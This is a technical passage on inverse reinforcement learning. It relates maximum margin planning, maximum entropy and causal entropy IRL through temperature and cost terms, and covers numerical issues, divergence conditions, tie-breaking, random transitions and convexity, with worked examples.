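Low temperatures and long routes also cause numerical errors. A route with reward −100 at $T=0.1$ contributes $e^{-1000}$, which ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. The usual fix is to store $V$ instead of its exponential and subtract the largest exponent before each sum. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues tried a standard eigenvector solver, which works directly with the exponentials. It was accurate near the destination, but farther away it often returned negative numbers, which have no logarithm.

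### Hard planning at temperature zero

As $T$ goes to zero, the soft backup becomes

$$V(s)=\max_a\big[r(s,a)+c\,\Delta(s,a)+V(s')\big].$$

This is a shortest-path problem in which each segment has length $-r(s,a)-c\,\Delta(s,a)$. In the example, the junction has value $\max(0.5,\,1)=1$ and home has value $\max(3,\,3.5)=3.5$, so the hinge loss is 1. The forward pass simply follows the best action from the origin, and the features of that one path replace the expected features.

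Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard fast search, requires that no segment have negative length. Adding the cost shortens every segment the driver did not use, and may make some lengths negative. Barnes and colleagues' listed settings for maximum margin planning include a fixed bias 0.001 larger than the margin, apparently to prevent this. The bias also penalises every segment, which favours routes with fewer segments.

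*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) describes both kinds of planning as one optimisation, with an entropy term for the sum over paths and none for the best path. The previous section described the losses in much the same way.

Loops make soft planning harder than hard planning. Dijkstra's algorithm finalises each state's value once, but soft values on a network with loops depend on each other, so a solver has to sweep over the states repeatedly until the values settle. If only the destination starts with a value, information travels back one step per sweep, so a state 100 steps away needs at least 100 sweeps. Barnes and colleagues start instead from the hard values, which a shortest-path search finds quickly and which always lie below the soft ones. This made training 16% faster with no loss of accuracy.

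### The horizon effect

With three actions, one soft backup exceeds the hard backup by at most $T\log 3$, about $1.1T$. This excess enters the value of the previous state, where another backup can add as much again, so over 100 steps the soft value can exceed the hard one by up to $100\,T\log 3\approx 109.9\,T$. These dimensions are realistic for the Google Maps data, where the average drive has 99.5 segments and Barnes and colleagues restructured the graph so that no state has more than three actions.

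For a less extreme case than a tie between all paths, suppose a route has 100 junctions. Each junction offers one best action and two small detours, which are each worse by 1 and rejoin the route before the next junction.

| Temperature | Probability of the best action at one junction | Probability of the best route | Soft value minus hard value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.576 | $10^{-24}$ | 55.1 |
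| 0.2 | 0.987 | 0.262 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.991 | 0.0009 |

At $T=0.2$, each individual turn is almost deterministic, but the model takes the best route only about a quarter of the time. A researcher who judges the temperature from individual turns would wrongly conclude that the model is nearly a hard planner.

The temperature does not have to fall in proportion to the length of the route, though. If every detour is worse by at least $g$, the best route has probability at least $1-\delta$ once

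$$T\le\frac{g}{\log(2n/\delta)},$$

where $n$ is the number of junctions. For $n=100$ and $\delta=0.01$, this is about $g/10$, and ten times as many junctions would lower it only to about $g/12$. The size of $g$ matters much more. Two parallel streets whose rewards differ by 0.01 need a temperature near 0.001 before the model reliably chooses the better one, and cities have many such pairs.

### When the path sum diverges

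A network with loops has infinitely many paths, so the sum itself may be infinite. Suppose a driver can circle either of two blocks and return to the same state, and each circuit has reward $-\ell$. There are $2^k$ ways to make $k$ circuits, and together they contribute a factor of $(2e^{-\ell/T})^k$. Summed over $k$, this is finite only if

$$\ell>T\log 2.$$

The penalty for each circuit must outweigh the growth in the number of ways to make it. Adding the cost makes this condition stricter, because the cost is added again on every circuit. For a circuit with cost $d$, the condition becomes $\ell-c\,d>T\log 2$.

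With $\ell=1$ and $T=1$, the likelihood loss is finite because the penalty of 1 exceeds the threshold of 0.693. If each loop has cost 0.5 and $c=1$, the net penalty is 0.5, so the softmax-margin loss is infinite at the same weights. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the threshold to 0.347, which makes this loss finite. At temperature zero, the best path has a finite value as long as no loop has a positive reward after the cost is added.

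Barnes and colleagues prove the general convergence condition for the likelihood, which Ziebart had noted briefly in 2010. Let $B$ be the matrix whose entry for each pair of non-destination states is the exponentiated reward of moving from the first to the second, or zero if no such move exists. Each entry of $B^k$ sums the exponentiated rewards of all $k$-step paths between two states, so the sum over paths of every length is $I+B+B^2+\dots$. This series converges exactly when the largest eigenvalue of $B$ is below 1. The same argument applies to the softmax-margin loss, with entries $\exp([r+c\,\Delta]/T)$. In the two-loop example, $B$ has the single entry $2e^{-(\ell-cd)/T}$, which is also its eigenvalue.

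The proof does not cover the case where the eigenvalue is exactly 1, but the paper's next theorem correctly assumes that the loss is infinite there. In the example, the series becomes $1+1+1+\dots$, which diverges, and the sum diverges for the same reason on any network where every state can reach every other before the destination.

The expected number of circuits grows sharply even before the threshold. At $T=1$ and without the cost, it rises from 2.8 at $\ell=1$ to 145 at $\ell=0.7$, and the expected features, and therefore the gradient, grow just as sharply. The solver also slows down, because each sweep multiplies its error by the eigenvalue. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes about 23 sweeps at $\ell=1$ and about 1,000 at $\ell=0.7$. This explains why Barnes and colleagues saw large spikes in the loss and failures to converge when rewards came close to zero. They managed the problem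 by choosing the initialisation, learning rates and stopping conditions carefully.

Zero weights are always on the wrong side of the threshold if the network has a loop, so training cannot start there. The Google Maps models started instead from estimated travel times plus hand-tuned penalties. The weights that give a finite loss form a convex set, so any weights on the straight line between two safe choices are also safe, but a long gradient step can still leave the set. A sufficient test is cheap. The largest eigenvalue is never more than the largest row sum of $B$, so the loss is finite if

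$$\sum_a\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(s,a)+c\,\Delta(s,a)}{T}\Big)<1$$

at every state other than the destination. With three actions of equal reward, $T=c=1$ and a cost of 1 per segment, each segment needs a penalty above $1+\log 3$, about 2.1. For the likelihood, 1.1 is enough.

Capping the number of steps, as Snoswell and colleagues do, keeps every sum finite. But if the eigenvalue is above 1, the longest permitted paths dominate the sum, and the learned reward depends on the cap chosen.

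### Which tied path the limit selects

When several paths tie for the highest cost-augmented reward, $q$ becomes uniform over them as $T$ goes to zero. Choosing uniformly among tied actions at each junction would give a different distribution over paths.

For example, suppose a driver's destination on a street grid is two blocks east and one block north, and every block has the same reward. Three shortest routes tie, and two of them begin by going east, so the limiting policy goes east first with probability 2/3. A driver who chose evenly between the two equally good first moves would go east with probability 1/2.

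The soft backup explains why the imbalance persists as $T$ falls. After a first move east, two best continuations remain, so the soft value there exceeds the hard value by $T\log 2$. After a first move north, only one remains, so the soft and hard values are equal. The difference between the two moves' soft values vanishes as $T$ falls, but the probabilities depend on that difference divided by $T$, which is $\log 2$ at every temperature and gives odds of two to one.

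*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) shows the same effect in reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus added to the reward, for problems with random transitions and discounting. With finitely many states and actions, the limit is the optimal policy with the most entropy, where each state's entropy is weighted by the discounted time spent there. If the reference policy is not uniform, the limit is the optimal policy closest to the reference. Discounting makes later choices matter less. In the grid example, a discount factor $\gamma$ changes the odds of going east from 2 to $2^\gamma$, so $\gamma=0.9$ gives a probability of 0.65.

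Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, obtain the even choice among actions by computing the values at a much lower temperature $\sigma$ and then choosing actions at $T$, with $\sigma/T$ going to zero. With $\sigma=T^2$, the odds of going east in the grid become $2^{T}$, which tends to 1. In their three-state example, the ordinary limiting policy never takes one of two equally good actions in the first state, because the other gives more even behaviour later. The two-temperature method takes both equally often.

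Rounding errors can also decide a tie, because dividing by a tiny temperature magnifies them. Jhaveri and colleagues lowered the temperature to $10^{-9}$ in 64-bit and in 32-bit arithmetic, and the ordinary method approached a different optimal policy in each. Their own method was more stable, though rounding could still affect it. Even less is settled for continuous actions. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) proves that its policies end up placing all probability on the set of best actions, but doesn't establish how they divide it among those actions.

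Either way of breaking ties is acceptable for fitting a reward by the hinge loss, because any mixture of tied best paths gives a valid subgradient. A shortest-path search returns only one of the tied paths, often depending on the order in which it examines them. Tie-breaking matters more when someone uses the low-temperature model to predict how traffic will divide between equally good routes.

Earlier work bounded the soft policy's shortfall from the optimal reward by a multiple of $T$. Müller and Cayci also prove that this shortfall falls like $e^{-\delta/T}$, up to a power of $1/T$, where $\delta$ is the smallest loss from a single suboptimal action. In the example with 100 junctions, lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the expected shortfall from 0.009 to 0.0000004.

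### Smoothing the hinge loss

A researcher who wants the maximum-margin reward may still compute it with soft planning, because soft planning gives a smooth loss, which is easier to minimise. The hinge loss's subgradients need not shrink near the minimum, so subgradient methods must take ever smaller steps.

*Accelerated Training of Max-Margin Markov Networks with Kernels* (Zhang, Saha and Vishwanathan, 2013) compares how many iterations various methods need to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. The table gives the orders of growth, where $G$ is the largest length of a feature vector. The paper's "likelihood" includes the cost, so the first row is the softmax-margin loss at $T=1$.

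| Loss | Method | Planning | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-margin, $T=1$ | Bundle method or exponentiated gradient | Soft | $\frac1\lambda\log\frac1\varepsilon$ |
| Hinge | Bundle or cutting-plane method | Hard | $\frac{G^2}{\lambda\varepsilon}$ |
| Hinge | Exponentiated gradient | Soft | $\frac{G^2\log\lvert Y\rvert}{\lambda\varepsilon}$ |
| Hinge | Excessive gap (their method) | Soft | $G\sqrt{\frac{\log\lvert Y\rvert}{\lambda\varepsilon}}$ |

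Bundle and cutting-plane methods build a model of the loss from the linear pieces found so far. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the number of iterations in the first row, multiplies it by 100 in the next two and by 10 in the last. (The methods measure the distance to the optimum in slightly different ways, so the comparison is approximate.)

Subgradient methods are in the same class as the second row. *Block-Coordinate Frank-Wolfe Optimization for Structural SVMs* (2012) shows that batch subgradient and cutting-plane methods are special cases of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, and derives a rate of $1/\varepsilon$ for both. Researchers had hoped to improve on this rate for cutting-plane methods, which often converge quickly in practice. *Lower Bounds on Rate of Convergence of Cutting Plane Methods*, by Zhang, Saha and Vishwanathan, shows that no better rate is possible for these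 methods.

The obvious plan is to fix a low temperature and minimise the smooth loss, but this gains less than the first row suggests. Softening raises the loss by up to $T\log|Y|$, so guaranteeing an error below $\varepsilon$ takes a temperature of about $\varepsilon/\log|Y|$. The curvature of the loss can be as large as $G^2/T$, and gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to the ratio of this curvature to $\lambda$. Substituting the temperature gives

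$$\frac{G^2}{\lambda T}\approx\frac{G^2\log|Y|}{\lambda\,\varepsilon},$$

apart from a factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. That is no better than working with the kinks directly. Accelerated gradient methods, which carry momentum from one step to the next, need only the square root of this number, and here smoothing pays off.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a very small fixed temperature makes the problem ill-conditioned and causes numerical errors. Their method therefore starts warm and lowers the temperature roughly as $1/k^2$ over iterations $k$. After $k$ iterations, the remaining gap is at most

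$$\frac{6\,G^2\log|Y|}{\lambda\,(k+1)(k+2)},$$

where $G$ now bounds the difference between the features of any path and those of the demonstration. The length of the route enters through $\log|Y|$, which is 109.9 for 100 steps with three actions, and again through $G$, because features add up along a path. The authors left experiments to future work, so the advantage is a proved bound rather than a measured speed-up.

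They attribute the faster rate to the information each planner returns. Hard planning returns only the linear piece of the loss for the winning path. Soft planning averages over all paths, including those that would win if the weights changed slightly.

These rates matter less for very large data sets. Each iteration of a batch method plans a route for every demonstration, which is impractical with 110 million trips. Barnes and colleagues updated their model after every eight trips. With such small samples, gradient noise usually limits progress, and ordinary stochastic methods need on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ updates even for a smooth loss. The choice between soft and hard planning then depends more on the time per update and the reward that each produces.

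### Costs that do not add up over steps

The backups require a cost that adds up over steps, and some natural costs do not. One is the number of distinct segments that a route uses and the driver did not. On a route with loops, a segment adds to this count only on the first visit, so the planner would have to track which segments it has already used, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of segments. Counting every visit avoids this, but it adds the cost again each time the route repeats a loop.

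Other costs require the planner to remember only a little about the route so far. Barnes and colleagues score a predicted route partly by intersection over union, the number of segments it shares with the driver's route divided by the number that appear in either. If the route repeats no segments, a planner can track how many of its segments are in the driver's route and how many are not, include both counts in the state, and add the whole cost on arrival. For a trip of 100 segments, this could multiply the number of states by about 10,000, which is feasible on a small map but not on one with 200 million states.

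A cost of 1 for any route other than the driver's is even easier to compute with. It multiplies every other route's term in the sum by $\exp(c/T)$, so the planner can compute the ordinary sum, subtract the driver's term, multiply the rest by that factor and add the driver's term back. At temperature zero, the planner must find the best route and, if that is the driver's, the second best too.

Some margin methods multiply the cost by the reward difference instead of adding it. Tsochantaridis and colleagues proposed one such variant, called slack rescaling, in which each path competes with the score

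$$\Delta(y,y^*)\,\big(1-w\cdot[\varphi(y^*)-\varphi(y)]\big).$$

The product of the two factors is not a sum over steps, although each factor is. Zhang and colleagues note that a modified dynamic program can find the maximum, but it remains unclear how to use soft-planning methods for this objective.

If none of this works, a researcher can score a short list of candidate routes, for which any cost function is easy to compute. Barnes and colleagues rejected a similar shortcut, re-ranking the five or so routes that Google Maps already suggests, because the route the driver took was often not among them.

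## When actions have random outcomes

On a road network, the driver's choice of turn settles which segment comes next. Many other decisions have less certain results. A robot's wheels slip, a gust pushes a helicopter sideways, and a driver who heads for a drawbridge may find it raised. The probability of a path then depends on the agent's choices and on chance. Let $P(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and let a policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ give the probability of each action in each state. A policy produces the path $y$ with probability

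$$p_\pi(y)=g(y)\prod_t\pi(a_t\mid s_t),\qquad g(y)=\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $g$ also includes the probability of the starting state. The agent controls $\pi$ but has no control over $g$.

### Why a distribution over paths goes wrong

The simplest extension of maximum entropy IRL multiplies each path's exponentiated reward by its chance factor:

$$p(y)\ \propto\ g(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{w\cdot\varphi(y)}{T}\Big).$$

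The 2008 paper on taxi drivers derived this model heuristically. Snoswell and colleagues later gave a proper derivation, showing that it is the distribution closest to $g$ in KL divergence among those that match the demonstrated features. Gammelli and colleagues also include the environment's randomness in the path distribution and fit the reward by likelihood.

Gleave and Toyer (2022) give a small example of the problem in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can take a long, certain route to a goal worth 1, or try a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The average reward of trying the shortcut is −49.5. At $T=1$ and without discounting, the three possible paths have weights $e$, $e/2$ and $e^{-100}/2$, so the path model gives the long route probability 2/3, the successful shortcut 1/3 and the failed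 shortcut almost 0. No agent could behave this way, because the shortcut fails half the time.

Moving the chance factor into the exponent shows the cause:

$$g(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{w\cdot\varphi(y)}{T}\Big)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{w\cdot\varphi(y)+T\log g(y)}{T}\Big).$$

In effect, the agent can secure a favourable coin flip by giving up $T\log 2$ units of reward, however much is at stake. This penalty falls to zero with the temperature, so lowering the temperature makes the problem worse. At $T=0$ the soft maximum becomes the highest reward of any possible path, however improbable, which is the value for a planner who chooses outcomes as well as actions.

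The remedy is to restrict the distributions that compete. For a path distribution that comes from a policy, the chance factors cancel inside the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,g)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Minimising this divergence over policies makes the agent's choices as random as the matched features allow. The path model minimises the same divergence over all path distributions, including those that no policy can produce. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) points out that the solution of a maximum entropy problem over paths may not factor into a policy and the given transition probabilities.

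### Causal entropy

The negative of that last expression is the causal entropy of the policy,

$$H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) proposed maximising causal entropy subject to feature matching. "Causal" means the probability of each action depends only on what the agent has observed so far. The ordinary conditional entropy of actions given states also conditions on later states, which can reveal the action. In the shortcut example, an observer who sees the agent in the bad state knows it tried the shortcut.

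Gleave and Toyer also show that the entropy of whole paths is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. An agent that maximises path entropy therefore gets a bonus for taking actions with unpredictable results. An action that leads to one of two equally likely states earns a bonus of $T\log 2$, even if the agent had no other action to choose.

Maximising causal entropy leads to a soft backup with an average over outcomes:

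$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=T\log\sum_a\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)}{T}\Big).$$

The policy is $\pi(a\mid s)=\exp([Q(s,a)-V(s)]/T)$. When each action has one certain outcome, this is the backup from the previous section. The path model replaces the average of $V(s')$ over next states with $T\log\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\exp(V(s')/T)$, which is never lower than the average, by Jensen's inequality. For the shortcut at $T=1$, the path model's value is 0.31 and the average is −49.5. The causal model uses the average, so it gives the shortcut a probability of about $10^{-22}$.

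Another reason to use causal entropy for predicting behaviour is that it has a guarantee the path model lacks. Ziebart and colleagues prove that their 2010 model minimises the worst-case log-loss among predictors that see only the past, given the matched features and known transition probabilities.

### Visit counts and the min-max objective

The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that a policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. A set of visit counts is achievable if it is non-negative and satisfies

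$$\sum_a\mu(s',a)=P_0(s')+\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s',$$

where $P_0$ is the distribution of starting states. (For a problem with a fixed number of steps, the state includes the time.) The equation says that arrivals at a state must equal departures from it. It also builds in the randomness of the environment, so a planner who picks the best achievable counts can't pick outcomes. As in the forward pass for a road network, the expected features are the sum of $\mu_\pi(s,a)\,\varphi(s,a)$, so they are linear in the counts.

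Gleave and Toyer say that the causal entropy problem is not convex in general, while Ziebart and colleagues treat it as convex. These claims are compatible because they use different variables. Expected features depend on products of action probabilities from successive steps, so the matching condition is not linear in the action probabilities at each step. It is linear in visit counts, and also in the probabilities of whole action sequences, which are the variables Ziebart and colleagues use.

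The loss that belongs to this problem is the best entropy-regularised return minus the demonstrated return:

$$M_T(w)=\max_\pi\Big[w\cdot\mathbb{E}_\pi[\varphi]+T\,H(\pi)\Big]-w\cdot\varphi(y^*).$$

Training minimises it over $w$, hence the name min-max. It has the same form as the dual expression for the likelihood loss, with policies in place of arbitrary path distributions and causal entropy in place of path entropy. Its gradient is again the model's expected features minus the demonstrated ones.

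At $T=0$ the entropy disappears, leaving the best expected reward of any policy minus the demonstrated reward. This is the perceptron loss, or maximum margin planning without its cost term. Adding the cost to the reward of each step restores the margin:

$$M_{T,c}(w)=\max_\pi\Big[w\cdot\mathbb{E}_\pi[\varphi]+c\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta]+T\,H(\pi)\Big]-w\cdot\varphi(y^*).$$

With $T=0$ and $c=1$, this is the structured hinge loss for random transitions. Ratliff and colleagues wrote maximum margin planning in terms of visit counts, so the maximum in their loss was already over policies.

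The cost function $\Delta$ needs to be chosen more carefully when actions have random outcomes. If $\Delta$ counts states that the demonstration did not visit, an agent that makes exactly the same choices as the demonstrator will still have a positive cost whenever chance takes it to one of those states. The demonstrator's own policy is then treated as a competitor to the demonstration. One fix is to count only the times the agent chooses a different action in a state that the demonstration visited.

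Ziebart and colleagues compared maximum margin planning with causal entropy on a simulated helicopter. They generated five imperfect hovering flights of 100 steps each by adding noise to the actions of an optimal controller, then judged the learned controllers by the true cost function. The margin method did badly, they argue, because no cost function has an optimal flight that matches the demonstrated features. The causal entropy controller did better than the demonstrations. These results are evidence about noisy choices more than about random outcomes, because in a linear system with quadratic costs, Gaussian noise in the transitions adds only a constant to the values and leaves the controller unchanged.

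### The return decomposition

The other natural loss is the likelihood of the demonstrated actions, given the states in which the demonstrator took them. The transition probabilities don't depend on $w$, so they drop out, and what remains is

$$N_T(w)=-T\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices maximise the same quantity, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls the partial likelihood.

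Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they also bound how quickly the estimates improve with more data, work out how $N_T$ and $M_T$ are related. (They write $\beta$ for the temperature and $T$ for the number of steps.) The formula for the policy gives, at each step,

$$-T\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)=V(s_t)-r(s_t,a_t)-\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s_t,a_t)\,V(s').$$

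Now define the luck of the step as the value of the state that the agent reached minus the average value of the states it might have reached:

$$\delta_t=V(s_{t+1})-\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s_t,a_t)\,V(s').$$

Substituting this into the previous line gives

$$-T\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)=V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})-r(s_t,a_t)+\delta_t.$$

Summed along the path, the intermediate values cancel and leave $V(s_1)$, the value of the starting state. The min-max loss contains the average of this value over possible starts, and the difference between the two is the luck of the start, $\delta_0$. Hence

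$$N_T(w)=M_T(w)+\sum_{t\ge 0}\delta_t.$$

The luck of a step has mean zero given the state and action, whatever policy the demonstrator follows. The two losses are therefore equal on average over the whole population of demonstrations, at every $w$, which is the first part of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's Theorem 3.1. In a finite sample, they are equal if the transitions and the starting state are deterministic, because every $\delta_t$ is then zero, but otherwise the luck in the sample makes them differ.

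The second part of the theorem covers a case where the losses agree even under random transitions. If the learner can choose any policy $\pi$ from some class and defines the reward as $r(s,a)=T\log\pi(a\mid s)$, every state has value zero, so no next state is better than another. Min-max reward learning then reduces to behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the demonstrated actions. This reward reproduces the policy but doesn't describe what the agent wants beyond the next action.

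This distinction is less clear in other accounts. Gleave and Toyer do say that their equivalence proof requires the demonstrated transitions to follow the true probabilities, which they may not do exactly in a finite sample. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the gradient of the sample likelihood as the demonstrated features minus the model's, without stating this condition. Under random transitions, that expression is the negative gradient of the min-max loss. The gradient of $N_T$ instead compares, at each state the demonstrator reached, the features expected from there under the policy with those expected after the chosen action. The observed transition affects this gradient only by determining the state where the demonstrator next chooses an action.

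### A lucky outcome

In the smallest example, the only action leads with equal probability to a state worth $w$ or a state worth 0, and the only demonstration reaches the state worth $w$. Since the agent had no choice, the demonstration contains no information about $w$.

The action has probability 1 at every $w$, so $N_T(w)=0$ and the likelihood is flat, as it should be. The best expected return is $w/2$ and the demonstrated return is $w$, so $M_T(w)=-w/2$. This loss keeps falling as $w$ grows, and only the penalty stops it. With $\lambda=0.01$, the learned value is $w=50$. The error arises because the min-max loss counts a lucky outcome as an intended one. Adding the missing term, $\delta_1=w-w/2=w/2$, brings the sum back to zero.

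Temperature does not affect this, because a policy with only one available action has no entropy. The hinge loss has the same problem, since it also equals $-w/2$ when both outcomes have cost zero. It could not be negative on a deterministic network, but it can be here because no policy can guarantee the lucky outcome.

More demonstrations reduce the error. If a fraction $f$ of them reach the good state, the average min-max loss is $(\tfrac12-f)w$ and the learned value is $(f-\tfrac12)/\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.01$, the learned value is 5 if 55 of 100 demonstrations reach the good state, and 0.5 if 5,050 of 10,000 do. Both counts are one standard deviation above the mean.

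Ziebart and colleagues note that the problem cannot arise if the demonstrated features are averages under the model's transition probabilities, because some policy is then guaranteed to match them. In the example, this means replacing the observed outcome with the average of the two possible outcomes, which makes the min-max loss flat. With longer paths, the researcher must first estimate the demonstrator's policy, including in states that no demonstration reached, and then compute its expected features.

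### Convexity

The likelihood avoids this mistake but loses convexity. The min-max loss is a maximum of functions that are linear in $w$ apart from a constant, so it is convex for any transition probabilities. In the likelihood, each step contributes the convex function $V(s_t)$ and subtracts an average of later values, which are also convex. The subtracted average cancels against the next step when outcomes are certain, but only partly when they are random, and the remainder can make the loss non-convex.

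Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show the effect in a problem with two states, $x$ and $y$, and two steps. The agent starts in $x$. Action $a$ leads to $y$, while $b$ leads to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability. At the second step, $a$ earns $w_x$ in state $x$ or $w_y$ in state $y$, and $b$ earns nothing. In the one demonstration, the agent takes $b$, lands in $y$ and then takes $a$. The table compares the losses at $T=1$ for two choices of weights and the point halfway between them.

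| $(w_x,\,w_y)$ | Likelihood loss $N_1$ | Min-max loss $M_1$ | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 1.292 | 0.346 | 0.946 |
| (−1, 3), halfway | 1.643 | 0.275 | 1.368 |
| (−4, 2) | 1.480 | 0.426 | 1.054 |

The likelihood loss is higher halfway than at either end, so it isn't convex. The luck term causes this. The demonstrator chose the gamble over the certain move to $y$, which suggests that $x$ was not much worse than $y$, so the likelihood loss rises as the gap between their values widens. The min-max loss falls instead, because the demonstration turned out well.

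The likelihood loss remains convex if only the starting state is random, because it then equals a min-max loss that uses the observed starting states in place of their true distribution.

### Which likelihood connects to the hinge loss

On a deterministic network, the log-likelihood loss and the min-max loss are the same function, and adding the cost and lowering the temperature leads to the hinge loss. With random transitions, the two losses differ, and only the min-max loss still has the hinge loss as its limit. Like the rest of the family, it is still a soft or hard maximum minus the demonstrated reward.

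The action likelihood has a different limit. As $T$ goes to zero, $N_T$ tends to

$$\sum_t\big[V(s_t)-Q(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

with the values now computed by hard planning. This is the total amount of expected reward that the demonstrator gave up by choosing worse actions than the best available. It is zero if every choice was optimal given what the agent could know, however the outcomes turned out. At the three settings in the table it equals 1, 1.5 and 1, so lowering the temperature does not restore convexity either.

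The action likelihood is the better objective for a small sample from a very random environment, because it depends on how well the model predicts the choices, not on their random outcomes. The min-max loss is easier to minimise, and its error from random outcomes shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method for random transitions can make the best statistical use of the data and remain computationally tractable.

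## Frameworks that contain both IRL methods

Several inverse reinforcement learning frameworks cover both maximum margin planning and maximum entropy IRL without starting from the softmax-margin loss. A loose enough framework can cover almost any two methods, so it matters whether the framework has a setting that turns one method into the other or only describes both in the same notation.

### A dissimilarity for each method

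*Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2008) treats every IRL method as minimising a dissimilarity $J(w)$, which increases as the demonstrations become less similar to the behaviour that is optimal under the reward. All the methods in the paper use a reward that is linear in the features and improve its weights $w$ step by step. They differ in their choice of $J$ and in whether each update adds to the weights or multiplies them.

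Ratliff and colleagues had set their method apart from IRL partly because it learns from a series of separate planning problems. Neu and Szepesvári answer that such a series is a single decision problem with disconnected parts. For one demonstrated route on a road network, their entries for the two methods become

$$J_{\text{MMP}}(w)=\max_y\big[w\cdot\varphi(y)-c\,m(y)\big]-w\cdot\varphi(y^*)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

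$$J_{\text{ME}}(w)=\log Z(w)-w\cdot\varphi(y^*),$$

where $m(y)$ is the number of the driver's segments that route $y$ also uses. The first entry penalises overlap with the driver's route, whereas the hinge loss adds a cost for departing from it. The two are equivalent, because

$$-c\,m(y)=c\,\big[m(y^*)-m(y)\big]-c\,m(y^*)$$

and the last term is the same for every route. $J_{\text{MMP}}$ is therefore the regularised hinge loss minus a constant, with a cost equal to the number of the driver's segments that a route misses. If the driver takes A, this cost is 1 for B and 2 for C. It also suits networks with loops, since going round a loop never earns a bonus.

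The framework connects methods mostly by changing parts of $J_{\text{MMP}}$. Setting $c=\lambda=0$ leaves the perceptron loss, and multiplicative updates on that loss give MWAL, a game-theoretic method by Syed and Schapire. Setting $c=0$ and $\lambda=1$ with a particular choice of step sizes gives Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm. Neu and Szepesvári observe that the maximum entropy IRL update comes close to the perceptron's when the best path is much more probable than the others.

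These links run from the hinge loss ($T=0$, $c=1$) through the perceptron loss ($T=0$, $c=0$) to the likelihood ($T=1$, $c=0$). They connect the two methods only through the perceptron loss, which zero weights minimise. In the parsing experiments, which treat a sentence's grammatical tree as a path of rule choices, the perceptron did significantly worse than either method.

Neu and Szepesvári also doubt whether maximum entropy IRL counts as IRL, since its dissimilarity does not involve an optimal policy. This doubt weakens once the formula includes a temperature $T$, because the path distribution is optimal for an agent whose objective is reward plus $T$ times entropy, and it approaches ordinary optimal behaviour as $T$ falls toward zero.

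### A likelihood and a prior

In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim recast the same methods as Bayesian inference. They prefer the maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward, the single reward with the highest posterior probability, to the posterior mean, because the mean also averages over rewards that contradict the demonstrations. In their five-state example, the mean reward made the wrong action optimal in one state, even though the prior was centred on the true reward.

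Their posterior has the form

$$P(w\mid D)\ \propto\ \exp\big(\beta f(D;w)\big)\,P(w),$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $f$ measures how well the reward fits them, and $\beta$ scales the fit. Each method has its own $f$ and its own prior:

| Method | Fit $f$ for one demonstration | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning "without the loss function" | $w\cdot\varphi(y^*)-\max_y w\cdot\varphi(y)$ | Gaussian |
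| Maximum entropy IRL | $\log P(y^*\mid w)$ | Uniform |

The "loss function" missing from the first row is the cost $\Delta$. (The row is for linear slack. For squared slack, the printed formula squares $f$ and needs a minus sign, because otherwise a worse fit would raise the posterior.) The equivalence holds for a version of maximum margin planning without this cost, and so without a margin. In that version, $f$ is the negative of the perceptron loss, so with a Gaussian prior centred on zero the most probable reward is the zero reward.

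Restoring the cost creates a different problem. For each $w$, a likelihood must assign probabilities that add up to one over all the demonstrations the driver might have given, and $\exp(-\text{hinge loss})$ does not meet this requirement. As before, a route's cost is the number of its segments that the driver did not use. If the driver takes A, the costs are 1 for B and 3 for C. If the driver takes B, they are 1 for A and 3 for C, and if the driver takes C, they are 2 for both A and B.

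| Weights | Driver takes A | Driver takes B | Driver takes C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,\,0)$ | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.135 | 0.235 |
| $(0.5,\,2)$ | 0.368 | 0.223 | 0.018 | 0.609 |
| $(1,\,3)$ | 1 | 0.135 | 0.007 | 1.142 |

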